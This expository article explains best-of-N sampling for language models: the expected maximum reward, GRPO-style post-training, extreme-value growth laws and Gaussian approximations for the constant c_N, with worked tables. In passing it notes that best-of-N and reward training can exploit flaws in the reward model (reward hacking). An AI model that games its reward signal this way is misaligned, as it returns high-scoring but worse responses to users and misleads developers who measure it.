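# Best-of-N sampling and the expected maximum reward: when a Gaussian approximation is good enough to predict it and train for it

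## Best-of-N sampling and the quantity it maximises

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's output by using more computation at the time of use, without changing the model. The model generates N separate responses to a prompt, a second model gives each a numerical score, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The method's performance on a prompt is measured by the expected maximum of the N scores. If the scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then for a given N the expected maximum equals their mean plus a known constant times their standard deviation. This formula makes it possible to predict the result of a large N from a few responses, and to train a model for a large N with little computation, provided that the upper tail of the real score distribution is close enough to Gaussian.

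The method goes back to early work on training language models with human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues tried it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sampled between 8 and 512 summaries of a text, scored them, and kept the top one. *WebGPT* (2021) applied the method to a model that answered questions using a web browser. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. *WebGPT* calls the method rejection sampling, but Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reserves that name for a related method, in which engineers then fine-tune the model on the top-scoring responses.

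Best-of-N remains in wide use, according to both *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), though the latter notes that the method can exploit flaws in the scorer. Lambert adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques. Anthropic's researchers experimented with several of these for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sampling independent lines of reasoning and picking one by majority vote, with a second language model, or with a learned scoring function (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*).

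### Policy, response and reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on everything before it. For a fixed prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses y. This distribution is the model's policy, written π(y | x). The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability, which training raises or lowers, is the sum of their logarithms. Responses drawn for the same prompt usually differ, and the draws are independent, so a server with enough capacity can generate all N at once. Papers also call a response a completion, or a rollout when it comes from a training run.

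A reward model is a function r(x, y) that assigns a single number to a prompt and a response. Engineers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with a part that produces one score, and then fit it to human comparisons between pairs of responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book and adds the subtitle *A Statistical Perspective*, explain the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores r_1 and r_2, a person prefers the first with probability

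1 / (1 + e^−(r_1 − r_2)).

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% preference, and a two-point lead to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score on a prompt would leave the fit to the data unchanged. A score of zero has no special meaning, and a good policy can have a negative average. Jacobson and colleagues point out that raw scores are therefore not comparable from one prompt to the next.

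Best-of-N draws N responses y_1, …, y_N independently from π(y | x), computes the reward R_i = r(x, y_i) for each, and returns the response with the largest R_i.

### The expected maximum

Run best-of-N twice on the same prompt and the two winning scores will probably differ. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, therefore work with the average over repeated runs, the expected maximum:

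V_N(x) = E[ max(R_1, …, R_N) ].

For N = 1, the expected maximum reward is the mean reward. For larger N, it depends on the whole distribution of rewards the policy produces on a given prompt, and increasingly on the upper end of that distribution as N grows.

For example, suppose a response scores 0 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.1. With two responses, the maximum is 0 only if both score 0, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. The maximum is at most 1 if neither scores 2, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. So the maximum is 1 with probability 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 and 2 with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the expected maximum is V_2 = 0.56 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 = 0.94. The calculation for four responses is the same, with fourth powers in place of squares.

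| N | Maximum is 0 | Maximum is 1 | Maximum is 2 | V_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5936 | 0.3439 | 1.28 |

The second response adds 0.34 to the expected maximum. The third and fourth together add another 0.34, so each adds about half as much as the second.

Over many prompts, the natural target is the average of V_N(x), with the maximum taken within each prompt before averaging. Averaging the prompt above with one on which every response scores exactly 1 gives 0.80 for N = 1 and 1.14 for N = 4, and all of the gain comes from the prompt where responses vary. Since scores on different prompts have no common scale, a prompt with widely spread scores can also dominate the average only because of its units.

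On mathematics or programming tasks, an automatic checker can replace the reward model, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. V_N is then the probability that at least one of N answers is correct. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz et al., 2025) notes that this is equivalent to pass@N, a common measure in those fields. With a learned reward model, V_N measures only the score, which can be an inaccurate measure of quality.

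### How post-training changes the policy

After pretraining on large amounts of text, developers adjust a model further in a stage known as post-training. Much of it uses policy-gradient methods, which repeat the following steps over many prompts:

1. Sample m responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Convert the m scores into m advantages, A_1, …, A_m. An advantage is a weight, positive for responses that should become more likely and negative for those that should become less likely.
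4. Move the model's parameters θ a small step in the direction (1/m) Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x). The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y_i fastest.
5. Include in the same step a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began.

Methods of this family differ mainly in the third step. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so that A_i = R_i − R̄. GRPO-Z also divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, four responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3, so their GRPO advantages are −2, −1, 0 and +3. The standard deviation is 1.87, so the GRPO-Z advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If all four rewards were ten times larger, the GRPO advantages would also be ten times larger,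 but the GRPO-Z advantages would stay the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale of the scores, but it also magnifies small differences on prompts where all responses score nearly alike.

These names follow *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), a paper on training for best-of-N, but usage varies. The original GRPO already included the division, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the version without it is often called Dr. GRPO.

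Subtracting the group mean makes the step less noisy without changing its average direction, which is still the direction that raises the mean reward fastest. In this sense, GRPO is a method for increasing V_1.

The penalty in the fifth step is normally a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the current policy, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model π_ref agree exactly. A coefficient β sets its strength, so that training maximises

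mean reward − β × KL divergence,

averaged over prompts. Liu and colleagues give the reason for it: without a restraint, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Lambert reports that many set-ups for training reasoning, where a checker supplies the reward, now leave the penalty out.

Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of responses the user sees, without changing the model's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the distributions of the winning response and a single draw as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and only 5.2 for N = 512.

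### Mean reward, maximum reward and the training budget

A developer who plans to deploy with best-of-N wants to maximise V_N minus the KL penalty. Ordinary post-training maximises the mean reward minus the same penalty, and the two objectives can have different optimal policies.

Suppose that, on one prompt, policy A scores 4 or 6 with equal probability, for a mean of 5, and policy B scores 3 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 3.35. The expected maximum of N responses from A is 6 − 2 × 0.5^N, because the maximum is 6 unless every response scores 4. Likewise, the expected maximum for B is 10 − 7 × 0.95^N.

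| N | V_N, policy A | V_N, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 5.88 | 4.30 |
| 8 | 5.99 | 5.36 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 6.92 |
| 128 | 6.00 | 9.99 |

B overtakes A at N = 11 and leads by almost four points at N = 128. Training that maximises only the mean would favour A, and if it started from B, it would lose most of the benefit of best-of-128 sampling. This reversal does not require a two-valued distribution. Of two Gaussian distributions, the one with the lower mean also has the higher expected maximum at large enough N if its standard deviation is larger.

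Real training runs can also cross like this. Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and with several rival rules, one of which weights only the best response in each group, in proportion to its lead over the second best. On 250 held-out prompts, that rule averaged −1.445 for a single response, below GRPO's −1.129. It had overtaken GRPO by N = 4, and at N = 128 it scored 12.510 against 12.149. This reversal is much milder than the one in the invented example. In the same experiment, GRPO-Z beat both at every N, so a higher mean and a higher maximum can occur together.

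Training on the mean is still a general concern. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on rewards makes a model's responses less diverse, and best-of-N gains nothing from near-copies. Chow and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem that the model may attempt several times. It may then be better to train the model to try different strategies than to repeat its single best attempt.

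The obvious remedy, sampling N responses per prompt during training and optimising their maximum, takes too much compute. At deployment, a user may care enough about one hard question to generate hundreds of responses, but training has to cover many prompts. One of the training sets in *What should post-training optimize?* contains 121,079 prompts, so a single pass with 512 responses each would take 62 million responses, compared with about 1.9 million with 16 each. When the training budget m is much smaller than the deployment budget N, the situation is called budget mismatch.

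The highest reward in a group of m responses is an estimate of V_m, which can be far below V_N when m is much smaller than N. Under policy B, 66% of groups of eight responses contain no 10. All eight responses then score 3, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A better advantage rule would not help, because eight scores of 3 don't show how often a higher reward occurs or how large it is.

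The way around this is a surrogate objective that can be estimated from m responses and stays close enough to V_N that raising one raises the other. Any such surrogate needs an assumption connecting the rewards in the group to the higher rewards that the group is too small to contain. Every smooth assumption of this kind fails for policy B. But reward models produce scores on a continuous scale, where the spacing between the better responses may well indicate how much higher the best of 128 would score.

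## How the expected maximum grows with N for different reward distributions

Whatever the shape of the reward distribution, V_N has an exact formula, diminishing returns from extra samples, and an upper limit. But how fast V_N grows depends on how quickly responses become rare as their scores rise.

### Exact formulas for any distribution

Fix a prompt, and let F(r) be the probability that a single response scores at most r. The highest of N scores is at most r exactly when all N scores are. Since the responses are independent,

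P(maximum ≤ r) = F(r)^N.

If the rewards have a continuous distribution with density f, the maximum has density N f(r) F(r)^(N−1). Both formulas are standard, and Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) derive them the same way in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*. V_N is the average of r under this density.

The result is easier to read in terms of ranks. Let u = F(r) be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than r, and let Q(u) be the score at rank u, so that Q(0.9) is the score at the 90th percentile. Q is the quantile function of the rewards. Then

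V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) is the density of the winner's rank, and it is the same for every continuous reward distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to describe best-of-N on a common scale. The winner's average rank is N/(N + 1), which is 0.8 for N = 4 and 0.992 for N = 128. The winner comes from the policy's top 1% of responses with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 4% for N = 4 and 72% for N = 128. With 128 responses, it comes from the top 5% in 99.9% of cases, so the scores of ordinary responses have almost no influence on V_128. Li and colleagues use this fact in their prediction method, which models only the upper tail.

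The gain from one more response also has an exact formula:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ F(r)^N (1 − F(r)) dr.

The integrand is the probability that the first N responses all score at most r and the next one scores above r. It is never negative, so another response cannot lower the expected maximum. Raising N by one multiplies the integrand by F(r), which is at most 1, so the gains shrink. In the earlier example with scores 0, 1 and 2, the second, third and fourth responses add 0.34, 0.21 and 0.14.

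Jacobson and colleagues treat these diminishing returns as the basic trade-off between reward and computation in best-of-N. *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum* (Correa and Romero, 2021) proves that the gain from each additional sample falls to zero whenever the mean reward is finite, but it can fall very slowly, and no general rate exists. For any function that grows more slowly than N, the paper constructs a distribution with a finite mean whose expected maximum grows as fast as that function.

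### Pass/fail rewards

The simplest case is a checker's score of 1 or 0. If a single response is correct with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and

V_N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The remaining shortfall, (1 − p)^N, shrinks by the same proportion with each new response.

| N | V_N, p = 0.05 | V_N, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 0.12 |
| 4096 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

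The shortfall on each prompt falls exponentially with N, but the average over many prompts can fall much more slowly. If p varied uniformly between 0 and 1 from prompt to prompt, the average shortfall would be 1/(N + 1), which falls as a power of N. The expected maximum quickly approaches 1 on easy prompts, and the later gains come from prompts on which a correct answer is rare.

For binary rewards, the probability p of scoring 1 determines the expected maximum at any given N, and the Gaussian formula doesn't apply. At p = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Adding 2.59 standard deviations to the mean would give V_128 = 1.80, but no response can score above 1.

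Continuous rewards are nonetheless closely related to this case. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, treat every threshold τ as a pass/fail test that a response passes if it scores above τ. If p(τ) is the probability of passing and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

V_N = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p(τ))^N] dτ.

Most responses pass a low threshold, so extra samples add little there. At high thresholds p(τ) is small, and the chance that at least one of the N responses passes is still rising when N is large. How fast p(τ) falls towards zero near the top of the reward range therefore determines how long V_N keeps growing.

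### A ceiling from the mean and standard deviation

Knowing only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards is enough to bound the expected maximum:

V_N ≤ μ + σ (N − 1)/√(2N − 1).

Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, and Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, published this result in the same issue of the same journal. A short proof follows from the rank formula. Since N u^(N−1) integrates to 1,

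V_N − μ = ∫₀¹ (Q(u) − μ)(N u^(N−1) − 1) du.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the integral of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. These sizes are σ for the first factor and √(N²/(2N − 1) − 1) for the second, which simplifies to (N − 1)/√(2N − 1).

The ceiling is 1.13 standard deviations above the mean for N = 4, 7.95 for N = 128 and 45.25 for N = 4096. For Gaussian rewards, the expected maximum at N = 128 is only 2.59 standard deviations above the mean, less than a third of the ceiling. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares a dozen ways of computing the Gaussian value, lists the ceiling among the inaccurate ones.

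This ceiling is loose because a distribution must be built for one particular N to reach it. Equality requires Q(u) − μ to be proportional to N u^(N−1) − 1. For N = 128, about 96% of responses then score between 0.13 standard deviations below the mean and the mean, while the rest extend up to 16 standard deviations above it. The expected maximum of this distribution is the full 7.95 standard deviations above the mean at N = 128, but only 0.37 at N = 4, far less than for a Gaussian, and 15.5 at N = 4096, about a third of the ceiling there.

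For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the expected maximum eventually grows more slowly than the ceiling, which grows like √(N/2). Downey proved this in 1990, and Correa and Romero give a simpler proof. Assuming symmetry lowers the ceiling only a little. Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi (2020), in *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics*, quote a bound for symmetric distributions that comes to 5.67 standard deviations at N = 128, still more than twice the Gaussian value.

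### How far best-of-N moves from the policy

The same rank argument yields the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used for the KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the policy. Suppose that two responses never tie. A response at rank u is then N u^(N−1) times as likely to be the final output of best-of-N as to be a single draw from the policy. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u, where log is the natural logarithm. Under the density N u^(N−1), the average of log u is −1/N. Hence

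KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.86 for N = 128 and 7.32 for N = 4096. It depends only on ranks, so it is the same for every reward without ties, however much the score improves.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, because a model can produce the same response twice, and identical responses tie. Papers on best-of-N had long treated it as exact. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. As N grows, best-of-N returns 1 almost every time, but 1 already had probability one half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.86 at N = 128 and keeps rising with N.

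More generally, if the top-scoring response has probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) once N is much larger than 1/ε. For long responses, the formula's error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. At N = 128, the error is therefore at most 0.01 if no response has a probability above about 3 in 10 million. Paragraph-length responses can easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

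*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the bound also extends to models with continuous outputs. It also bounds the reverse divergence, of the policy from best-of-N, by N − 1 − log N. This second bound is large, 122 for N = 128, because best-of-128 almost never returns the mediocre responses that the policy usually produces.

### The extreme-value theorem

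The exact formulas require the whole function F. For large N, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem shows that the maximum, suitably rescaled, can have only three types of limiting distribution. The theorem is analogous to the central limit theorem, but for maxima instead of averages.

Let M_N be the maximum of N independent draws. Suppose that there are numbers a_N and b_N > 0 for which the rescaled maximum settles down to a fixed distribution that is not concentrated on a single value:

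P((M_N − a_N)/b_N ≤ y) → G(y) as N → ∞.

Then, up to a shift and a change of scale, G must be one of the three distributions below, where κ > 0 describes the shape of the tail.

| Limit | G(y) | Typical rewards | Growth of V_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | exp(−(−y)^κ) for y < 0 | A hard upper limit, such as uniform | Levels off |
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−y)) | Exponential tail | log N |
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−y)) | Gaussian tail | √(log N) |
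| Fréchet | exp(−y^(−κ)) for y > 0 | Power-law tail | N^(1/κ) |

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the theorem to best-of-N and argues that these three limits cover most reward distributions. But the theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. With pass/fail rewards, for example, the maximum is almost always exactly 1 for large N, which leaves no variation to rescale.

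A rough calculation gives the growth laws. Pruszczyk and Schehr define the typical value of the maximum as the score a_N that, on average, one response in N exceeds, so N(1 − F(a_N)) = 1.

**Rewards with an upper limit.** For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the typical value is 1 − 1/N, and the exact expected maximum is N/(N + 1). V_N approaches the limit faster when more responses score close to it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a model whose output is a number and whose reward is minus the squared distance from the correct answer. The closest of N outputs is typically at a distance proportional to 1/N, so the reward falls short of its upper limit of zero by an amount proportional to 1/N².

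**Exponential tails.** If 1 − F(r) = e^(−r), the typical value is log N. The gain formula gives exactly 1/(N + 1) for the response after the Nth, so

V_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For large N this is close to log N + 0.577, and every doubling of N adds about 0.69. The probability that the maximum is at most log N + y is (1 − e^(−y)/N)^N, which tends to the Gumbel distribution function exp(−e^(−y)) as N grows.

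**Gaussian tails.** Far above the mean, the logarithm of a Gaussian tail probability is close to −(r − μ)²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to −log N gives the approximation r = μ + σ√(2 log N) for the expected maximum. It improves slowly as N grows, and Pruszczyk and Schehr warn of unusually large corrections at finite N. At N = 128, the approximation is 3.12 standard deviations above the mean, 20% more than the exact value of 2.59.

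**Power-law tails.** If 1 − F(r) is proportional to r^(−κ), the typical maximum is proportional to N^(1/κ), so each doubling of N multiplies it by 2^(1/κ). *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) bounds the expected maximum by κ/(κ − 1) · N^(1/κ) when 1 − F(r) = (1 + r)^(−κ) and κ > 1. For κ ≤ 1, the mean and V_N are both infinite. The Cauchy distribution, for which κ = 1, has a typical maximum of about N/π but no finite expected maximum.

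The theorem gives the distribution of the maximum, but the average of the maximum does not always follow from it, as the Cauchy case shows. A 1968 result by Pickands shows that it does for Gaussian rewards. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) uses this result to show that the average of the rescaled maximum tends to 0.577, the mean of the Gumbel distribution.

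V_N can grow at different rates for reward distributions that share the same limit. Tails of the form e^(−r^δ), where δ = 1 is exponential and δ = 2 has the Gaussian rate of decay, all have the Gumbel limit, but the typical maximum grows like (log N)^(1/δ). According to *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), the spread of the winning score across runs narrows as N grows if δ is above 1 and widens if δ is below 1. Repeated runs of best-of-N therefore give more similar winning scores as N grows when the tails are Gaussian, but not when they are exponential or heavier.

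For a language model, these laws are approximations over a range of N. A model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a highest possible value and V_N must eventually level off. A growth law can still describe N = 128 or N = 4096 well if the best possible response is far too rare to appear in a few thousand samples.

### Equal means and standard deviations, different maxima

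The table shows how many standard deviations the expected maximum lies above the mean for several distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. The power-law rewards have κ = 3, with 1 − F(r) = r^(−3) for r ≥ 1 before rescaling.

| N | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law, κ = 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 128 | 1.71 | 2.59 | 4.43 | 6.15 | 7.95 |
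| 4096 | 1.73 | 3.63 | 7.90 | 23.29 | 45.25 |

At N = 4, the first three distributions gain almost the same amount, and the power law gains the least. At N = 128, the power law gains the most, and the exponential distribution gains more than two and a half times as much as the uniform. So the mean and standard deviation alone do not determine V_N, and ranking distributions by their gains at small N can give the wrong order for large N. The KL divergence at each N is the same for all four distributions. At N = 128 it is 3.86, while the gains range from 1.71 to 6.15 standard deviations.

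The number of responses needed for further improvement varies even more. Raising the expected maximum by one standard deviation from its value at N = 128 takes about 180 responses in total with power-law rewards, about 350 with exponential rewards, and about 3,600 with Gaussian rewards. With uniform rewards, no number of responses is enough, because the highest possible reward is only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean.

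For Gaussian tails, the factor by which N must be multiplied to gain one more unit of reward rises with the score already reached. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates that for large N this factor is roughly e^(a_N/σ²), where a_N ≈ σ√(2 log N). For exponential rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the factor stays at about e ≈ 2.7.

A mixture of two Gaussians is harder to recognise from small samples. Suppose 90% of responses use a standard approach and have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% use a riskier approach and have Gaussian scores with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. The combined distribution has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1.18.

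| N | Winner is a risky response | Gain, mixture | Gain, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 128 | 39% | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| 4096 | 97% | 4.29 | 3.63 |

Gains are again measured in standard deviations of the whole distribution. Risky responses make up 10% of the samples, but at N = 4 the best response is a risky one less than 10% of the time. This share rises to half at about N = 220 and to nearly 100% at N = 4096. It approaches 100% as N grows because the maximum of the risky group, which has the wider spread, grows like 2√(2 log N), while the maximum of the standard group grows like √(2 log N).

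Yano and colleagues estimate where two such groups change places by setting their leading-order maxima equal, which gives

N* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

They describe this as a rough scale rather than an exact turning point. In the example, the estimate gives N* = 1.6, which is more than a hundred times too low. The estimate ignores how common each group is and relies on an approximation that is poor at small N.

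For this mixture, the single-Gaussian prediction is accurate to about 1% at N = 128 but too low by 0.66 standard deviations at N = 4096, so a developer who checked it only at N = 128 would miss the larger error.

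## The Gaussian case: mean plus a constant times the standard deviation

Suppose the rewards on a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each reward R_i then equals μ + σZ_i, where Z_i is a standard normal draw (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant do not change the order of the draws, so the response with the largest Z_i also has the largest reward. Taking the average over repeated runs gives

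V_N = μ + c_N σ, where c_N = E[max(Z_1, …, Z_N)].

The formula is exact for every N. The Gaussian maximum constant c_N depends only on N, so one table of constants covers every Gaussian reward distribution.

### The constant c_N

The density of the maximum gives c_N as an integral over one variable,

c_N = ∫ z · N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. For N = 2 the integral equals 1/√π, or 0.564. For general N it has no convenient closed form, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) recommends evaluating it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for every N up to 200.

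| N | c_N | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.465 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 0.394 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 0.342 |
| 32 | 2.070 | 0.304 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 0.274 |
| 128 | 2.595 | 0.251 |
| 256 | 2.827 | 0.232 |
| 512 | 3.044 | 0.217 |
| 1024 | 3.248 | 0.204 |
| 2048 | 3.442 | 0.194 |
| 4096 | 3.626 | 0.184 |

The constants are c_10 = 1.539, c_100 = 2.508 and c_1000 = 3.241. Going from 128 to 4096 responses multiplies the computation by 32 and raises the gain over a single response by 40%.

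The constant is also the weight of the standard deviation relative to the mean in V_N. Raising σ by one unit improves V_N as much as raising μ by 1.42 units when N = 8, or by 2.59 units when N = 128. Training for the best of 8 therefore gives too little weight to spread if the system will return the best of 128.

We can find the N at which one Gaussian policy overtakes another in the same way. Let policy A have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and policy B mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. B has the higher expected maximum when 4 + 1.5c_N > 5 + c_N, which means c_N > 2. Since c_27 = 1.998 and c_28 = 2.014, B overtakes A at N = 28.

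### The bound √(2 log N)

Many papers replace c_N with √(2 log N), which is an upper bound. Its proof uses the moment generating function of a standard normal variable, E[e^(λZ)] = e^(λ²/2).

Take any λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so e^(λc_N) is at most the average of e^(λ max Z_i). The largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum, so that average is at most N e^(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ,

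c_N ≤ (log N)/λ + λ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N). The proof does not use independence, so the bound also holds for correlated responses.

The bound grows at the right rate but is a poor estimate. Its error falls slowly, from 20% at N = 128 to 12% at N = 4096 and 8% at N = 1,000,000.

Errors of this size matter more when solving for N. For policies A and B above, replacing c_N with √(2 log N) gives a crossover at N = e², or about 7, instead of the true value, 28. The rough turning-point formula from Yano and colleagues makes the same replacement.

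### Better approximations

Extreme-value theory supplies a correction. Start from the typical value of the maximum, b, at which N(1 − Φ(b)) = 1. Far above the mean, 1 − Φ(b) is close to φ(b)/b, and the equation becomes

b² + 2 log b + log 2π = 2 log N.

Ignoring the two smaller terms on the left gives b = √(2 log N). Putting this value into log b gives b² ≈ 2 log N − log(4π log N). Taking the square root, again approximately,

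b_N = √(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N)).

This is the location of the limiting Gumbel distribution, whose scale is 1/√(2 log N). The mean of a Gumbel distribution exceeds its location by Euler's constant, γ = 0.577, times its scale. Hence

c_N ≈ b_N + γ/√(2 log N).

Leaving out Euler's constant makes a visible difference. At N = 128, b_N alone is 2.455, which is 5% too low.

A more accurate version computes the location and scale from normal quantiles. *Extreme Value Theory 3*, a web page with simulation code, sets the location to b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and the scale to a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)) − b, where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function. The estimate of the mean is again b + γa.

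Other approximations use a single normal quantile. Blom's formula from 1958 is

c_N ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25)).

Elfving's version replaces 0.375 with π/8 and adjusts the denominator to N + 1 − π/4. Chen and Tyler's formula is Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)).

| Method | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 128 | N = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.029 | 1.766 | 2.595 | 3.248 |
| √(2 log N) | 1.665 | 2.355 | 3.115 | 3.723 |
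| Gumbel, log log formula | 1.154 | 1.846 | 2.641 | 3.278 |
| Gumbel, quantile formula | 1.052 | 1.800 | 2.616 | 3.262 |
| Blom | 1.049 | 1.769 | 2.585 | 3.234 |
| Elfving | 1.062 | 1.781 | 2.594 | 3.242 |
| Chen and Tyler | 1.044 | 1.759 | 2.576 | 3.227 |

The log log formula is 12% too high at N = 4, 3.2% at N = 32, 1.8% at N = 128 and 0.9% at N = 1024, so it is more suitable for algebra with large N than for calculation with small N. Yano and colleagues report an average deviation of about 3–4% for the Gaussian extreme-value approximation at N = 32, so their early-stopping rule for best-of-N always generates at least 32 responses.

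Blom's formula is within 2% at N = 4 and within 0.5% at the three larger values, so it is good enough for most purposes. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Elfving's version is more accurate than Blom's from about N = 48. The same page gives a fitted fourth-degree polynomial in log N that is accurate to about 0.001 for N between 2 and 300 but is 0.012 too low at N = 1024.

These shortcuts are unnecessary when N is known in advance, because a program can evaluate the integral once for each N and store the result. The approximations are more useful for solving for N or seeing how V_N depends on it.

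### Why convergence to the Gumbel distribution is slow

The Gumbel limit treats the upper tail as exponential in the region where the maximum usually falls. But a Gaussian tail gets steeper as the score rises. At a distance y/b above the location b, the exponent of the Gaussian density is

−(b + y/b)²/2 = −b²/2 − y − y²/(2b²).

An exponential tail has only the first two terms. Since b² is roughly 2 log N, the missing term is roughly y²/(4 log N), which shrinks only as fast as 1/log N.

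At N = 128, for example, one response in 128 scores more than 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. In a Gaussian tail, 4.0% of those responses score at least one standard deviation above that threshold, whereas 6.4% would if the tail declined exponentially from the threshold at the same initial rate.

Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of constants makes the error shrink faster than 1/log N. He measured the error by the largest gap between the distribution function of the rescaled maximum and that of the Gumbel distribution, and showed that with suitable constants this gap is at most 3/log N. In *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013) lowered the bound to 1/log N for N ≥ 5 by using the location Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and the scale b/(1 + b²). They computed a gap of 0.015 for N = 1000, compared with 0.053 for Hall's constants. With their constants, the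 gap is still 0.005 at N = 10^10.

The log log formula converges slightly more slowly. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) proves that its largest gap is, to leading order, (log log N)²/(16e log N). The formula overestimates c_N at large N because the leading correction to Euler's constant in the paper's expansion of the mean is negative. At N = 128, the rescaled maximum averages 0.434, compared with a limit of 0.577.

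Very little of this error comes from having a limited number of responses. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) separates the approximation into steps. The first replaces Φ(z)^N with exp(−N(1 − Φ(z))), which introduces an error of order (log N)/N that soon becomes negligible as N grows. The larger errors come from the later steps, which replace the Gaussian tail with the exponential tail that the Gumbel distribution requires.

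Slow convergence therefore doesn't matter when c_N comes from the integral, because the integral uses the Gaussian distribution at the actual value of N rather than a limit. The accuracy of the prediction then depends only on whether the rewards are Gaussian.

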